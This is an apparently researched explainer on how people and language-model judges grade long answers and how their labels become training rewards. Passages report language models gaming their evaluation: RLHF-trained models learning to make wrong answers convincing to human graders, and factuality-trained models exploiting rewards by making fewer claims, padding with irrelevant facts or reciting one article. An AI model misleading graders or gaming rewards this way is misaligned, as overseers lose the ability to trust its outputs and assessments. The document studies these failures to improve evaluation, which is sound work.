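Software engineers have the same difficulty when they estimate how many bugs remain after an inspection. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the assumptions of capture-recapture don't fully hold and that the method underestimates the remaining faults. Some versions allow for differences in how easy bugs are to find and how good testers are at finding them. In an example from *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), six samples of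 test reports contained 12 different bugs, 7 of which appeared only once, and the model predicted 24 bugs in total. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate. Two annotators can therefore show a developer that errors remain, but they can't reliably show how many.

### How RLHF changed what graders accepted

Graders may also miss more errors after a model has trained on human feedback. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. Llama 2 7B chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly self-described teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, and they earned $3 for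 a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. They didn't know whether the model had been through RLHF.

The researchers trained the model with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of answers to this kind of question, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models. In a separate experiment, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests.

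| Task | Wrong judgments before RLHF | After | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, but evaluators approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Error rates rose for more than 70% of evaluators in each test, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, the wrong answers misled people far less often.

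Reading 5,000 tokens at an ordinary speed takes about 15 minutes, so the evaluators can't have read the passages in full within the time limit, and people with more time might have done better. Evaluators who said they were 50% confident in an answer counted as rejecting it, so part of the increase may come from unsure people becoming slightly more confident. The models are also small and old, and only the passages were long, not the answers. The experiment would be worth repeating with current models, long answers and no time limit.

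If the result carries over, a majority vote won't stop graders from accepting wrong answers. Suppose each wrong answer has a 65% chance of convincing each grader, independently of the others. A majority of three graders would then accept 72% of wrong answers. Rejecting an answer whenever any grader objects would lower this to 27%, but would also reject more correct answers.

### Does a model's critique help?

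A developer can give graders a list of possible faults written by a language model. OpenAI researchers tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). They asked labelers to find faults in summaries of passages that were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long. The summaries were at most a paragraph long, and some contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to spot. When labelers had assistance, they saw eight critiques written by a model and could copy or edit them.

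| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelers found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Reported faults that the summary's writer considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid faults per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The labelers had no time limit and were told to look for every fault, but without help they missed almost three quarters of the hidden flaws. Critiques helped considerably, although labelers still missed more than half. With critiques, labelers reported more faults and the share of valid reports hardly changed, so the number of invalid reports also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

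McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic based on GPT-4, mainly to review short pieces of code. Contractors who used the critic wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone. They also reported more problems that were trivial or invented, but fewer than the critic did by itself.

The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first annotator had called flawless. Contractors who reviewed an answer with a critique reporting a problem substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of showing people a critique, because the critic had already picked out the suspicious answers. Some contractors may also have accepted criticisms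 that were wrong.

*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) measured how often people accept false marks. Translation raters reviewed existing error marks, including some false ones the researchers had inserted, and could delete, change or add marks. Raters kept a median of 8.8% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese-English and 13.5% for English-German, although the researchers had expected almost none to remain. Reviewing still improved the marks overall, since separate groups of raters agreed more afterwards. A model's critique might do more harm than a false mark because it also includes an argument.

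The most relevant recent evidence for long text is *DeepFact*, a study of research reports. Experts who followed an automatic checker's verdict corrected far more labels than they made wrong. The help was clearly worthwhile there, but its benefit depends on how accurate the checker is.

It is therefore safer for annotators to mark the text on their own first, then revise their marks after seeing the critique. A developer can count the marks they added or removed, and can insert a few false criticisms to measure how often annotators accept them. Capture-recapture should also use the first set of marks, because annotators who have read the same critique tend to find and miss the same errors. Their marks overlap more, which makes the estimate of missed errors too low.

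*Analyzing Privacy Policies Using Contextual Integrity Annotations* (2018) found that recall was low mainly because annotators skipped items. It suggests a milder form of help, in which a developer tells annotators roughly how many items earlier annotators marked, but not which ones. This might encourage someone who has found two errors to keep looking, but it could also lead to false alarms if the earlier annotators marked too much.

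### Confident wording hides errors

An error is also easier to miss in an answer that sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, answered yes-or-no questions about errors in each response, including whether it was factually wrong. The researchers checked a sample themselves. The table excludes refusals.

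| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as often in authoritative ones. The researchers checked only 300 answers across five instructions, or about 60 each, so 24.6% is roughly 14 answers. Authoritative answers may not have contained more errors than cautious ones, but they almost certainly contained more than a third as many, the ratio that the crowdworkers' labels suggest.

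The crowdworkers were supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical annotator spent less than three minutes on two answers. In an earlier part of the study, agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a scale similar to kappa, which the researchers considered good. Annotators can agree well and still miss most of the errors, because two people who both overlook a false date give the same label.

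Asking about each error separately therefore didn't prevent the bias. Annotators also let their general impression of an answer affect the separate labels. When the researchers showed them an answer to a different prompt, they rightly called it irrelevant, but also called it false and self-contradictory more often than they should have.

Hosking and colleagues didn't test whether highlighting passages would reduce the effect of tone, and Wen and colleagues leave open whether more detailed feedback would have made their evaluators harder to mislead. Highlighting alone may not help much, since annotators who trust a confident sentence have no reason to highlight it. Requiring a label for every sentence would make annotators consider each one, but they could still approve it without looking anything up.

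Checking extracted claims seems more promising because it hides most of the answer's tone. A fact-checker who sees only "the bridge opened in 1887" can't tell how confident the answer sounded. But extraction may also drop a hedge. If the answer said the bridge "may have opened in 1887", the checker would then judge it as harshly as one that stated the date as fact.

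## When can a language model grade long answers?

Labelling long answers by hand is slow, and people miss many errors, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade text. The reliability of its grades depends on what they ask it to decide and what they give it to check the answer against.

### Four ways to use a judge

| Task | What the judge might return for the two histories of the bridge | Main difficulty |
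| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose between answers | "A" | The order of the answers can change the choice |
| Score one answer | A: 7 out of 10. B: 7 out of 10 | Many answers get the same score |
| Answer rubric questions | B mentions the flood but contradicts itself | The rubric may not cover a fault |
| Mark errors | B, sentence 27: contradicts sentence 4 | False alarms add up in a long text |

A judge can also rank several answers at once. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) had models mark errors by returning the type of each error, the exact sentence and, optionally, a short explanation.

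### Position, length and self-preference

A judge has a position bias if it favours an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that judges favoured the first answer for every criterion and language it tested. When judges compared the relevance of two answers in both orders, they chose whichever came first both times in 17.9% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 2.9%. Swapping the labels on the answers can also change the verdict, according to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026).

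Position bias can be much stronger on long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) had models compare 263 pairs of creative texts in both orders. The two verdicts conflicted on 10.6% of the pairs for Kimi-K2.6, 62.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Flipping a coin for each verdict would produce a conflict 50% of the time.

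A consistent judge can still be wrong. When a judge contradicts itself after the answers are swapped, one of its two verdicts matches the human label, so the pair counts as half right. If every comparison produced a verdict, the published accuracies imply that Kimi-K2.6 was right on about 57% of the pairs where it was consistent, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on about 72%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was consistent on only about 100 pairs, which were probably the easier ones. Still, this suggests that a developer can get useful verdicts even from a judge with a strong position bias by running both orders and treating contradictions as ties.

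*PRIMEAPE* measures length bias by comparing how much model judges and people favour longer answers, since longer answers are sometimes better. GPT-4o-mini favoured them 11.3 points more than people did and Llama 3.3 70B 9.9 points more, but Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them about 2 points less. A correction that suits one judge could therefore increase another's bias.

Judges also tend to favour their own answers and those of related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether yes-or-no criteria prevent this. They looked at criteria that an answer objectively failed, and calculated

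self-preference ratio = share the judge wrongly passes in its own answers / share it wrongly passes in unrelated models' answers

For example, a judge that wrongly passes 15% of failed criteria in its own answers and 10% in other models' answers has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the judge is as lenient with other models' answers as with its own.

On instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were statistically significant. On programming problems, most judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. This could happen without GPT-5 recognising and favouring its own code, because a model that writes a bug after misunderstanding a problem may misunderstand it again as a judge. GPT-5 also judged 97% of all the criteria correctly, so its errors were rare, though very unevenly distributed.

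Self-preference was significantly worse when judges compared two answers than when they scored answers or used a rubric. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced it but didn't remove it. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. Pombal and colleagues measured this against the majority vote of five judges because HealthBench has no objective labels for these answers. Criteria that penalise a fault were more vulnerable to self-preference than criteria that reward something good, which is a problem for long answers, where a developer most needs to know about the faults.

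A model may also rank its own answers highly because they are good. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) accounts for this by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. If outside judges rank an answer 2.5 on average and the model that wrote it ranks it 1.7, the difference of 0.8 counts as self-preference, after a correction for position.

### How judges do on long outputs

Chen and colleagues released the benchmark LongJudgeBench in June 2026. It combines six human-labelled datasets, and its texts average 9,250 tokens. They tested eight judges: Qwen3-32B with reasoning, Qwen3-32B without reasoning, Qwen3-Max, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. The table shows average accuracy across the eight when the judges are given only the task and the text, when they also get a rubric, and when they get a reference such as a correct answer or an expert's report.

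| Dataset | Median tokens | Task and text only | With rubric | With reference | As texts get longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepResearch Bench: research reports in Chinese | 9,605 | 55% | 71% | 63% | Rises, then falls |
| RealDeepResearch: research reports in Chinese and English | 9,610 | 42% | 48% | 42% | Falls |
| SurGE: scientific surveys, structure | 35,949 | 55% | 62% | 61% | Falls |
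| SurGE: scientific surveys, content | 35,949 | 58% | 49% | 54% | Falls |
| WritingPreferenceBench: creative writing | 2,179 | 58% | 58% | – | No fall, some judges improve |
| VerifyBench: worked solutions | 1,693 | 55% | 55% | 82% | Falls |
| MA: medical reviews, insight | 4,516 | 52% | 48% | 50% | No clear pattern |

The best combination, Qwen3-Max with references, averaged 67.4%. Giving judges the correct answer in VerifyBench produced the largest gain in the table, because they had to compare answers instead of solving the problem. Rubrics helped most on DeepResearch Bench, where experts had scored the reports on four stated qualities. Neither references nor rubrics helped judges assess insight in medical reviews, though that dataset has only 90 comparisons.

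Some of the low figures understate what the judges can do. On RealDeepResearch, judges score each report separately, and the researchers derive preferences from the scores. If a judge's scores for two reports tie but the human scores differ even slightly, the pair counts as wrong. Without a rubric or reference, GPT-4o-mini matched only 35% of the human preferences and GLM-5.1 matched 51%, yet GPT-4o-mini's scores had the higher rank correlation with the human scores (0.35 against 0.29). Chen and colleagues also counted a case as wrong when the text exceeded the model's context window or when the model refused to grade it, as happened with some questions about criminal law.

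Other grading errors were real. In one, Qwen3-Max gave 9.26 out of 10 to a 12,000-token report that people scored 5.87. The user had asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecules is uncertain. The report covered simulation software at length but had only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation.

To see how length affects accuracy, the researchers split each dataset into four groups by length and tested four of the stronger judges without rubrics or references. Accuracy fell with length on some datasets but not on others, so they reject the rule that longer answers are always harder to grade. Even where accuracy fell, length may not be the cause. SurGE compares four surveys on each topic, including one from a simple system whose surveys average 2,156 tokens and two from more elaborate systems whose surveys average over 42,000. The pairs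 with the greatest average length therefore come from the two elaborate systems, and their surveys may be harder to tell apart than a good survey and a very short one. In VerifyBench, longer solutions probably belong to harder problems.

### Why do scores fall on long financial documents?

FinED-Bench, a test by He and colleagues, seems to show a much stronger effect of length. It contains 973 Chinese financial documents published in 2025, averaging about 4,500 words, and a harder set of 24 documents of 32,000 to 120,000 words. GPT-4o inserted errors into the documents, such as impossible dates, wrong units and conflicting clauses. A model got credit only if it quoted the right sentence and named the right type of error. The table shows the best F1 score any model achieved on each type of document.

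| Document type | Best F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Industry research reports | 59.7% |
| Stock research reports | 58.1% |
| Regulatory documents | 50.0% |
| Tender announcements | 44.6% |
| Legal documents | 29.2% |
| Company bylaws | 16.7% |
| Listing prospectuses | 14.8% |
| Bond prospectuses | 9.5% |

Research reports are among the shortest document types, and bylaws and prospectuses are the longest. He et al. conclude that length severely reduces performance, but the document types also contain different errors. The researchers planted mostly conflicting clauses, wrong legal references and ambiguous wording in legal documents, and mostly date, calculation and unit errors in research reports. GPT-4o's F1 was 81% for wrong units and 0% for ambiguous wording, so the mix of errors also matters. However, the errors in research reports were not all easy, since GPT-4o scored only 9% for calculation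 errors.

Length can also lower F1 without making any passage harder to check. Documents in the harder set are about 16 times as long as those in the main set but have fewer errors on average (3.5 versus 4.2). Suppose a model finds 60% of the errors in any document and raises one false alarm per 2,000 words. In the harder set, it would raise about 16 times as many false alarms per document and find slightly fewer errors, so its precision and F1 would be lower.

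| | Main set | Harder set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in words | 4,545 | 71,536 |
| Errors | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Errors found | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| False alarms | 2.3 | 35.8 |
| F1 | 56% | 10% |

F1 would fall almost as far as it did in the study even if the model read every passage equally well. The published results can't separate this effect from document type or from a real decline in attention. The harder set also has only 83 errors, so scores on the longest types are based on very few cases. Recall and false alarms per 1,000 words would be more informative than F1 here. The test described earlier, which inserted matching errors into answers of up to 8,000 tokens, is better evidence that length itself can make a judge miss errors.

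Splitting documents into chunks didn't solve the problem. With prompts that asked for every type of error and gave examples, chunking raised average recall from 28% to 38% but cut precision from 37% to 15%. Chunking also hides contradictions between distant passages, a type of error the researchers had planted.

GPT-4o had the best overall F1, 48.3%, but it had also generated the errors and helped to remove unsuitable ones. Two finance students scored 63.6% on a sample of 100 documents. They missed many errors, but more than 80% of the errors they reported were real. GPT-4o had higher recall than the students in all three categories of error, but most of its reports were wrong. These GPT results date from May 2025. GPT-5 appears only in a small English test, where it scored 53.4%.

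Reasoning helped models find errors, raising Qwen3-14B's F1 from 27.2% to 43.2%, but in LongJudgeBench it lowered the larger Qwen3-32B's average accuracy from 57.6% to 52.5%. Reasoning may help more with checking a calculation or comparing two dates than with deciding which story is better, though this is only a guess because the two tests differ in so many ways.

### Does the criterion matter more than the judge?

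A judge's choices can also be inconsistent with any ranking, as when it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for such cycles in four judges' comparisons of eight summaries for each of 30 news articles. Summaries of this kind usually have only a few sentences, far fewer than a long-form answer.

They also measured how far each judge's scores could be from human scores. The judge scores summaries that people have already rated from 1 to 5, and the method finds a margin large enough to cover at least 90% of the differences between the judge's scores and the human ones. If the margin is 1 point, a new score of 4 becomes the prediction set {3, 4, 5}. The human score will fall inside such sets at least 90% of the time on average if the new summaries resemble the old ones. A set that contains all five scores is uninformative because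 it rules none of them out.

The table gives the range across the four judges. "Consistency" here means agreement with the article, earlier called faithfulness.

| Criterion | Articles with at least one cycle | Average size of prediction set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 37–53% | 2.8–3.2 |
| Coherence | 33–50% | 3.0–4.5 |
| Consistency | 37–63% | 4.5–5.0 |
| Fluency | 53–67% | 4.8–5.0 |

Gupta and Kumar conclude that the criterion matters more than the judge. The set sizes mostly support this, but the choice of judge made a large difference for coherence. Even the best result is modest, because a set of three scores covers more than half the scale.

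The cycles are less alarming than they look, because each article's eight summaries form 56 groups of three, and any group can produce a cycle. For coherence, GPT-4o-mini had a cycle in 1.4% of the groups, and 47% of articles had at least one. If the cycles had been spread at random, about 55% of articles would have had one.

The judges may be able to assess fluency and consistency even though their sets for these qualities were wide. Nearly all the summaries were fluent. A judge that scored every summary 2 points too low would get wide sets even if it ranked them perfectly, and a developer could correct its scores by adding 2 points.

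Gupta and Kumar suggest using the size of a judge's set of scores to decide which summaries a person should check, because different judges produced wide sets for the same summaries. But their method uses the same margin for every summary, so the size depends only on the judge's score. With a margin of 2, a score of 5 gives {3, 4, 5} and a score of 3 gives all five scores. Judges that agree on scores will therefore often agree on sizes too, whether or not the summary is hard to judge.

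The criteria may rank differently on other texts. In *PRIMEAPE*, position bias was strongest for relevance, the criterion with the narrowest sets here. Judging coherence and faithfulness in longer texts also requires connecting distant passages, which summaries of a few sentences hardly test.

### How to validate a judge

A developer needs expert labels on the task the judge will grade, because a judge's accuracy on one task is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. In *LFQA-E*, GPT-4o matched 89% of the labels on Feedback-Bench, a general test of judges, and 70% of the expert choices that Xu and colleagues collected, but only 57.5% of the labels on *LFQA-E*'s own comparisons. The answers in those comparisons are fairly short, averaging 245 words in English and 308 characters in Chinese, but the researchers deliberately paired answers of similar quality.

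*LFQA-E* also allows ties, unlike most tests of judges, and gives judges a reference answer to check against. Judges still nearly always chose a winner. When people called two answers equally good, GPT-4o agreed 9.2% of the time in English and 14.6% in Chinese, and no other model in that comparison did better.

A developer should also measure misses and false alarms separately for each kind of fault, for example by comparing a model judge's labels with experts' labels on the same 300 sentences from histories of bridges.

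| Fault | Experts marked | Judge found | Judge's false alarms | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False statement | 60 | 45 | 15 | 90% |
| Contradiction | 6 | 1 | 3 | 97% |
| Insult | 3 | 3 | 9 | 97% |

The judge finds three quarters of the false statements, although this is the category where it looks worst. It misses five of the six contradictions, and three quarters of the insults it reports are false alarms. A random sample contains too few contradictions and insults to measure these rates well, so the developer would need to add texts known to contain them.

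The accuracy a model judge can reach depends on how well people agree, so 100% is usually the wrong standard. In *LFQA-E*, three new annotators with doctorates matched 79.9% of the labels on average. Models did clearly worse. The best in the main test, o1-mini, reached 60.9%, and GPT-5 reached 62.5% in a further comparison.

On DeepResearch Bench, the judges' agreement with experts was much closer to the experts' agreement with each other. With a rubric, all eight of Chen and colleagues' judges matched 69% to 72% of the preferences, and the reported agreement among experts was 68%. These figures aren't directly comparable because, as in Lv and colleagues' study, the labels combined the views of three experts. If every pair is equally hard, 68% agreement means that each expert picks the better report 80% of the time. A fourth expert would then match the majority of three on 74% of pairs, slightly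 more than the judges did. Chen and colleagues call reliable judging of long texts "far from solved", but on this dataset judges with a rubric may be almost as useful as an additional annotator.

### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

Even an imperfect judge can help a developer estimate how often a model makes errors. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) builds on a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The judge labels a large set, people label a small one, and the small set shows how far the judge's rate is off:

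estimate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the small set − human rate on the small set)

In the example above, experts marked insults in 1% of the 300 sentences, but the judge marked them in 4%. If the judge also marks insults in 4% of another 10,000 sentences, the corrected estimate is 4% − (4% − 1%) = 1%.

The method can also make an estimate more precise. Experts found false statements in 20% of the 300 sentences. From these labels alone, the standard error is

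√(0.20 × 0.80 / 300) = 0.023, or 2.3 points

The judge disagreed with the experts on 10% of the sentences, with as many misses as false alarms, so its rate was unbiased. With its labels on 10,000 more sentences, the formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives

√(0.16 / 10,000 + 0.10 / 300) = 0.019, or 1.9 points

Experts alone would have to label about 460 sentences to get a standard error this low, so the judge's 10,000 labels replace about 160 expert labels. Labelling more sentences with the judge would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 300 sentences used to measure its errors.

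The gain depends on the judge's accuracy, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds for a correction of this kind. In this example, a judge that disagreed with the experts on more than about 15.5% of sentences would make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. Rare faults require a much better judge. For insults, the correction would raise the standard error from 0.6 points to 1.0, although the judge was right on 97% of sentences. A developer can avoid this by giving the judge's labels less weight:

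estimate = human rate on the small set + weight × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the small set)

A weight of 1 gives the original method. For false statements, a weight of about two thirds would lower the standard error further, to 1.7 points, which is equivalent to using about 550 human labels.

These calculations assume that the sentences are independent and that the 300 are a random sample of the same kind of text as the 10,000. Sentences from the same answer usually aren't independent. Suppose all the sentences come from 30-sentence answers, and both the errors and the judge's mistakes have a within-answer correlation of 0.2. The 300 human labels then cover only ten answers, and the standard errors become 6.0 points without the judge and 4.9 with it. Spreading the 300 labels over more answers would reduce both standard errors.

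The human labels also have to match the quantity the developer wants to estimate. Labels on scattered sentences can't correct an estimate of how many answers contain a contradiction, because people have to check whole answers to find contradictions. The method also treats the human labels as correct. If the experts overlook half of the false statements and the judge finds them all, the correction will lower the judge's accurate estimate of the rate of false statements to the experts' mistaken one.

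Prediction-powered inference corrects only the average of the judge's 10,000 labels. It doesn't show which labels are wrong, so it can't improve them as training data.

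## How do passage labels become rewards in training?

A label such as "sentence 6 is false" can train a model only after a developer has turned it into a number and decided where in the answer the number belongs. Wu and colleagues set the pattern in 2023 with a method they called Fine-Grained RLHF. They trained one reward model for each class of error that their crowdworkers had marked in QA-FEEDBACK:

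- The relevance model reads each part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons. It gives −1 if it finds irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, and +1 otherwise.
- The fact model compares each sentence with the supplied passages and gives −1 if it finds an error, and +1 otherwise.
- The completeness model gives the whole answer one score, which can be any number.

Each score goes to the last token of the unit it describes:

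reward at a token = sum of (weight × score) for every unit that ends there − β × log(new probability / starting probability)

The last term is the usual per-token penalty for drifting from the starting model. Most tokens don't end a unit, so they receive only this penalty.

Suppose a four-sentence history of the bridge gives the wrong opening year in its third sentence. Every sentence is on topic and has no commas, and the completeness model scores the answer 0.4. The table leaves out the drift penalty and uses Wu and colleagues' weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

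| Sentence | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Reward at its last token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, true | +0.3 | +0.5 | – | 0.80 |
| 2, true | +0.3 | +0.5 | – | 0.80 |
| 3, false | +0.3 | −0.5 | – | −0.20 |
| 4, true | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.12 | 0.92 |

A holistic reward would put the whole 2.32 on the last token of sentence 4. PPO's value model, which predicts the reward still to come, would then have to learn from many answers that wrong years lower the total. With the dense reward, the low score comes at the end of sentence 3. If the value model had predicted 0.80 there, the score would be 1 point too low. PPO passes this shortfall back to earlier tokens, with a weight that shrinks by 5% per token in Wu and colleagues' settings. A token 10 places earlier receives 60% of it and one 50 places earlier receives 8%, so most of the penalty stays inside the false sentence.

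### Why longer answers can earn more

Because these rewards add up, a longer answer can earn more without being any better. Not counting completeness, the four sentences above earn 2.2 points. Twelve such sentences, three of them false, would earn 6.6 points with the same error rate.

Whether one more sentence pays depends on p, the chance that the fact model accepts it. An on-topic sentence adds

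0.3 + 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.2

on average, so it raises the total if the fact model accepts such sentences more than 20% of the time. An off-topic sentence adds p − 0.8, so even irrelevant text pays if the fact model is almost sure to accept it. Dividing the total by the number of sentences would remove this incentive but create the opposite one, because a single safe sentence would then earn the highest possible average.

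Wu and colleagues trained versions of the model, each without one of the three rewards, and scored the answers with all three reward models. The results show how much the relevance reward limited the answers' length.

| Rewards used in training | Parts judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.07 | 97 |
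| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| No fact reward | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied large parts of the supplied passages and sometimes repeated itself. The average answer length was 179, probably in tokens, though the paper doesn't give the unit. Answers were limited to 200 tokens, so this average suggests that many would have been longer without the limit.

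When trained without the fact reward, the model gave brief answers and made more mistakes. For example, it gave about $2 billion as the cost of raising the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, but in the source passage that figure is the cost of the entire disaster, including compensation and scrapping.

The weights also changed what the model wrote. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, average length fell from 110 to 75, and the share of sentences judged factual fell from 86% to 76%. Longer answers were more accurate here because the model could copy background from the passages, and most of its factual errors were in the sentences that answered the question directly. The fact model also made many of its mistakes on sentences that paraphrased a passage, so copying was safer. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite relationship with length when GPT-4o wrote biographies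 without passages to copy from. The biographies became less accurate as they got longer.

### Did the three rewards beat one preference score?

Wu and colleagues also had the same workers choose between answers, and trained an ordinary reward model on their choices. The table compares its accuracy with that of the other three. The third column estimates the accuracy of always giving the most common label, assuming that labels were as common in the test data as in the training data. The last column shows how much of the gap between that estimate and 100% each model closed.

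| Reward model | Accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Distance covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance of part of a sentence | 69.6% | 52% | 36% |
| Facts in a sentence | 77.8% | 68% | 30% |
| Which of two answers is more complete | 70.9% | 50% | 42% |
| Which of two answers is better overall | 57.2% | 50% | 14% |

The four tasks differ, so the raw accuracies aren't comparable, and the fact model's lead is mostly due to how common correct sentences are. The preference model still did worst after adjusting for chance. But the completeness model had an easier target, because its labels came from a program that counted how many of the relevant source sentences each answer covered, and a program is more consistent than a person choosing between two texts. The fact model was wrong about more than one sentence in five, so many of the rewards in training had the wrong sign.

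Workers then compared two models' answers to 200 test questions. One model was trained with the three rewards and the other with the preference reward. Workers preferred the three-reward model's answers on 61 questions and the preference model's on 49, and called the rest ties. Chance could easily produce a margin that small. The result was clearer on completeness alone, where the three-reward model won 39 comparisons and lost 19. It also made fewer factual and relevance errors. Training on preferences had reduced factual errors too, but it made irrelevance and repetition more common than before.

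These results suggest that the labels improved the qualities they described, but there is little evidence that readers liked the answers more overall. The experiment used T5-large, a very small model by current standards, and answers of about 100 tokens, which is well under 100 words. It also changed two things at once, because the three rewards differed from the preference reward in both what they measured and when they were given.

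### The same total, paid earlier

Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment separates the two. The holistic reward was 1 minus the Perspective score of the whole output. The dense reward for each sentence was the score of the text before it minus the score of the text up to and including it. Suppose an empty text scores 0 and the score of a four-sentence output changes as follows with each added sentence.

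| After sentence | Perspective score | Reward for the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 3, an insult | 0.60 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +0.10 |

The rewards add up to −0.50. Every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last scores remain (a telescoping sum). The holistic reward for the same output is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. The two totals differ by 1 for every output, and adding a constant to every total doesn't change which outputs are better. The dense version therefore trains the model toward the same goal, but with earlier feedback on which sentence raised the score. Extra sentences increase the total reward only if they lower the final score, as sentence 4 did here by diluting the insult.

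Giving rewards earlier seems to have helped. The researchers had GPT-2 large write four continuations for each of a set of prompts that often lead to toxic text, then averaged the scores of the most toxic continuation for each prompt.

| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Holistic reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 |

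The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of sentence rewards, because Wu and colleagues chose the settings for each method separately. They used a drift penalty of β = 0.1 for the model with sentence rewards and 0.3 for the other, and they report that a larger β leaves text more toxic. But a larger β also keeps text more fluent, and the model with sentence rewards was both less toxic and more fluent, so its weaker penalty can't explain the whole result.

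A dense reward should matter more in a long answer, where the insult may be hundreds of tokens from the end, but this experiment can't confirm that because its continuations had at most 48 tokens (two or three sentences). Perspective would also have been a poor choice for testing long answers. If it scored only the first 501 characters, as Talas and Hutchings found, its score could not change after that point, and every later sentence would get a reward of 0.

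### Rewarding accuracy in longer answers

Later work on factuality uses longer answers and newer models, but usually gives up the dense reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a model that reasons before it answers. They had found that two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, made unsupported claims 10 and 13 percentage points more often than comparable models without this reasoning. VeriScore checked the claims in each answer, and the reward was

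F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's, otherwise 0)

where T is the number of claims and F the number that search results support. An answer in the wrong format got −1.

The second and third terms are there because models exploited simpler rewards. When the reward was only the share of supported claims, the model learned to make fewer claims. Adding a reward for detail then encouraged irrelevant facts. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version identified him as an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A model could also score well on accuracy and detail by reciting the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question, so the third term has a judge compare the answer with one from the starting model.

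The table shows how the first two terms balance if λ is 0.1, a value chosen for illustration.

| Answer | F / (T + 1) | 0.1 × log(1 + F) | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 claim, supported | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| 10 claims, all supported | 0.91 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
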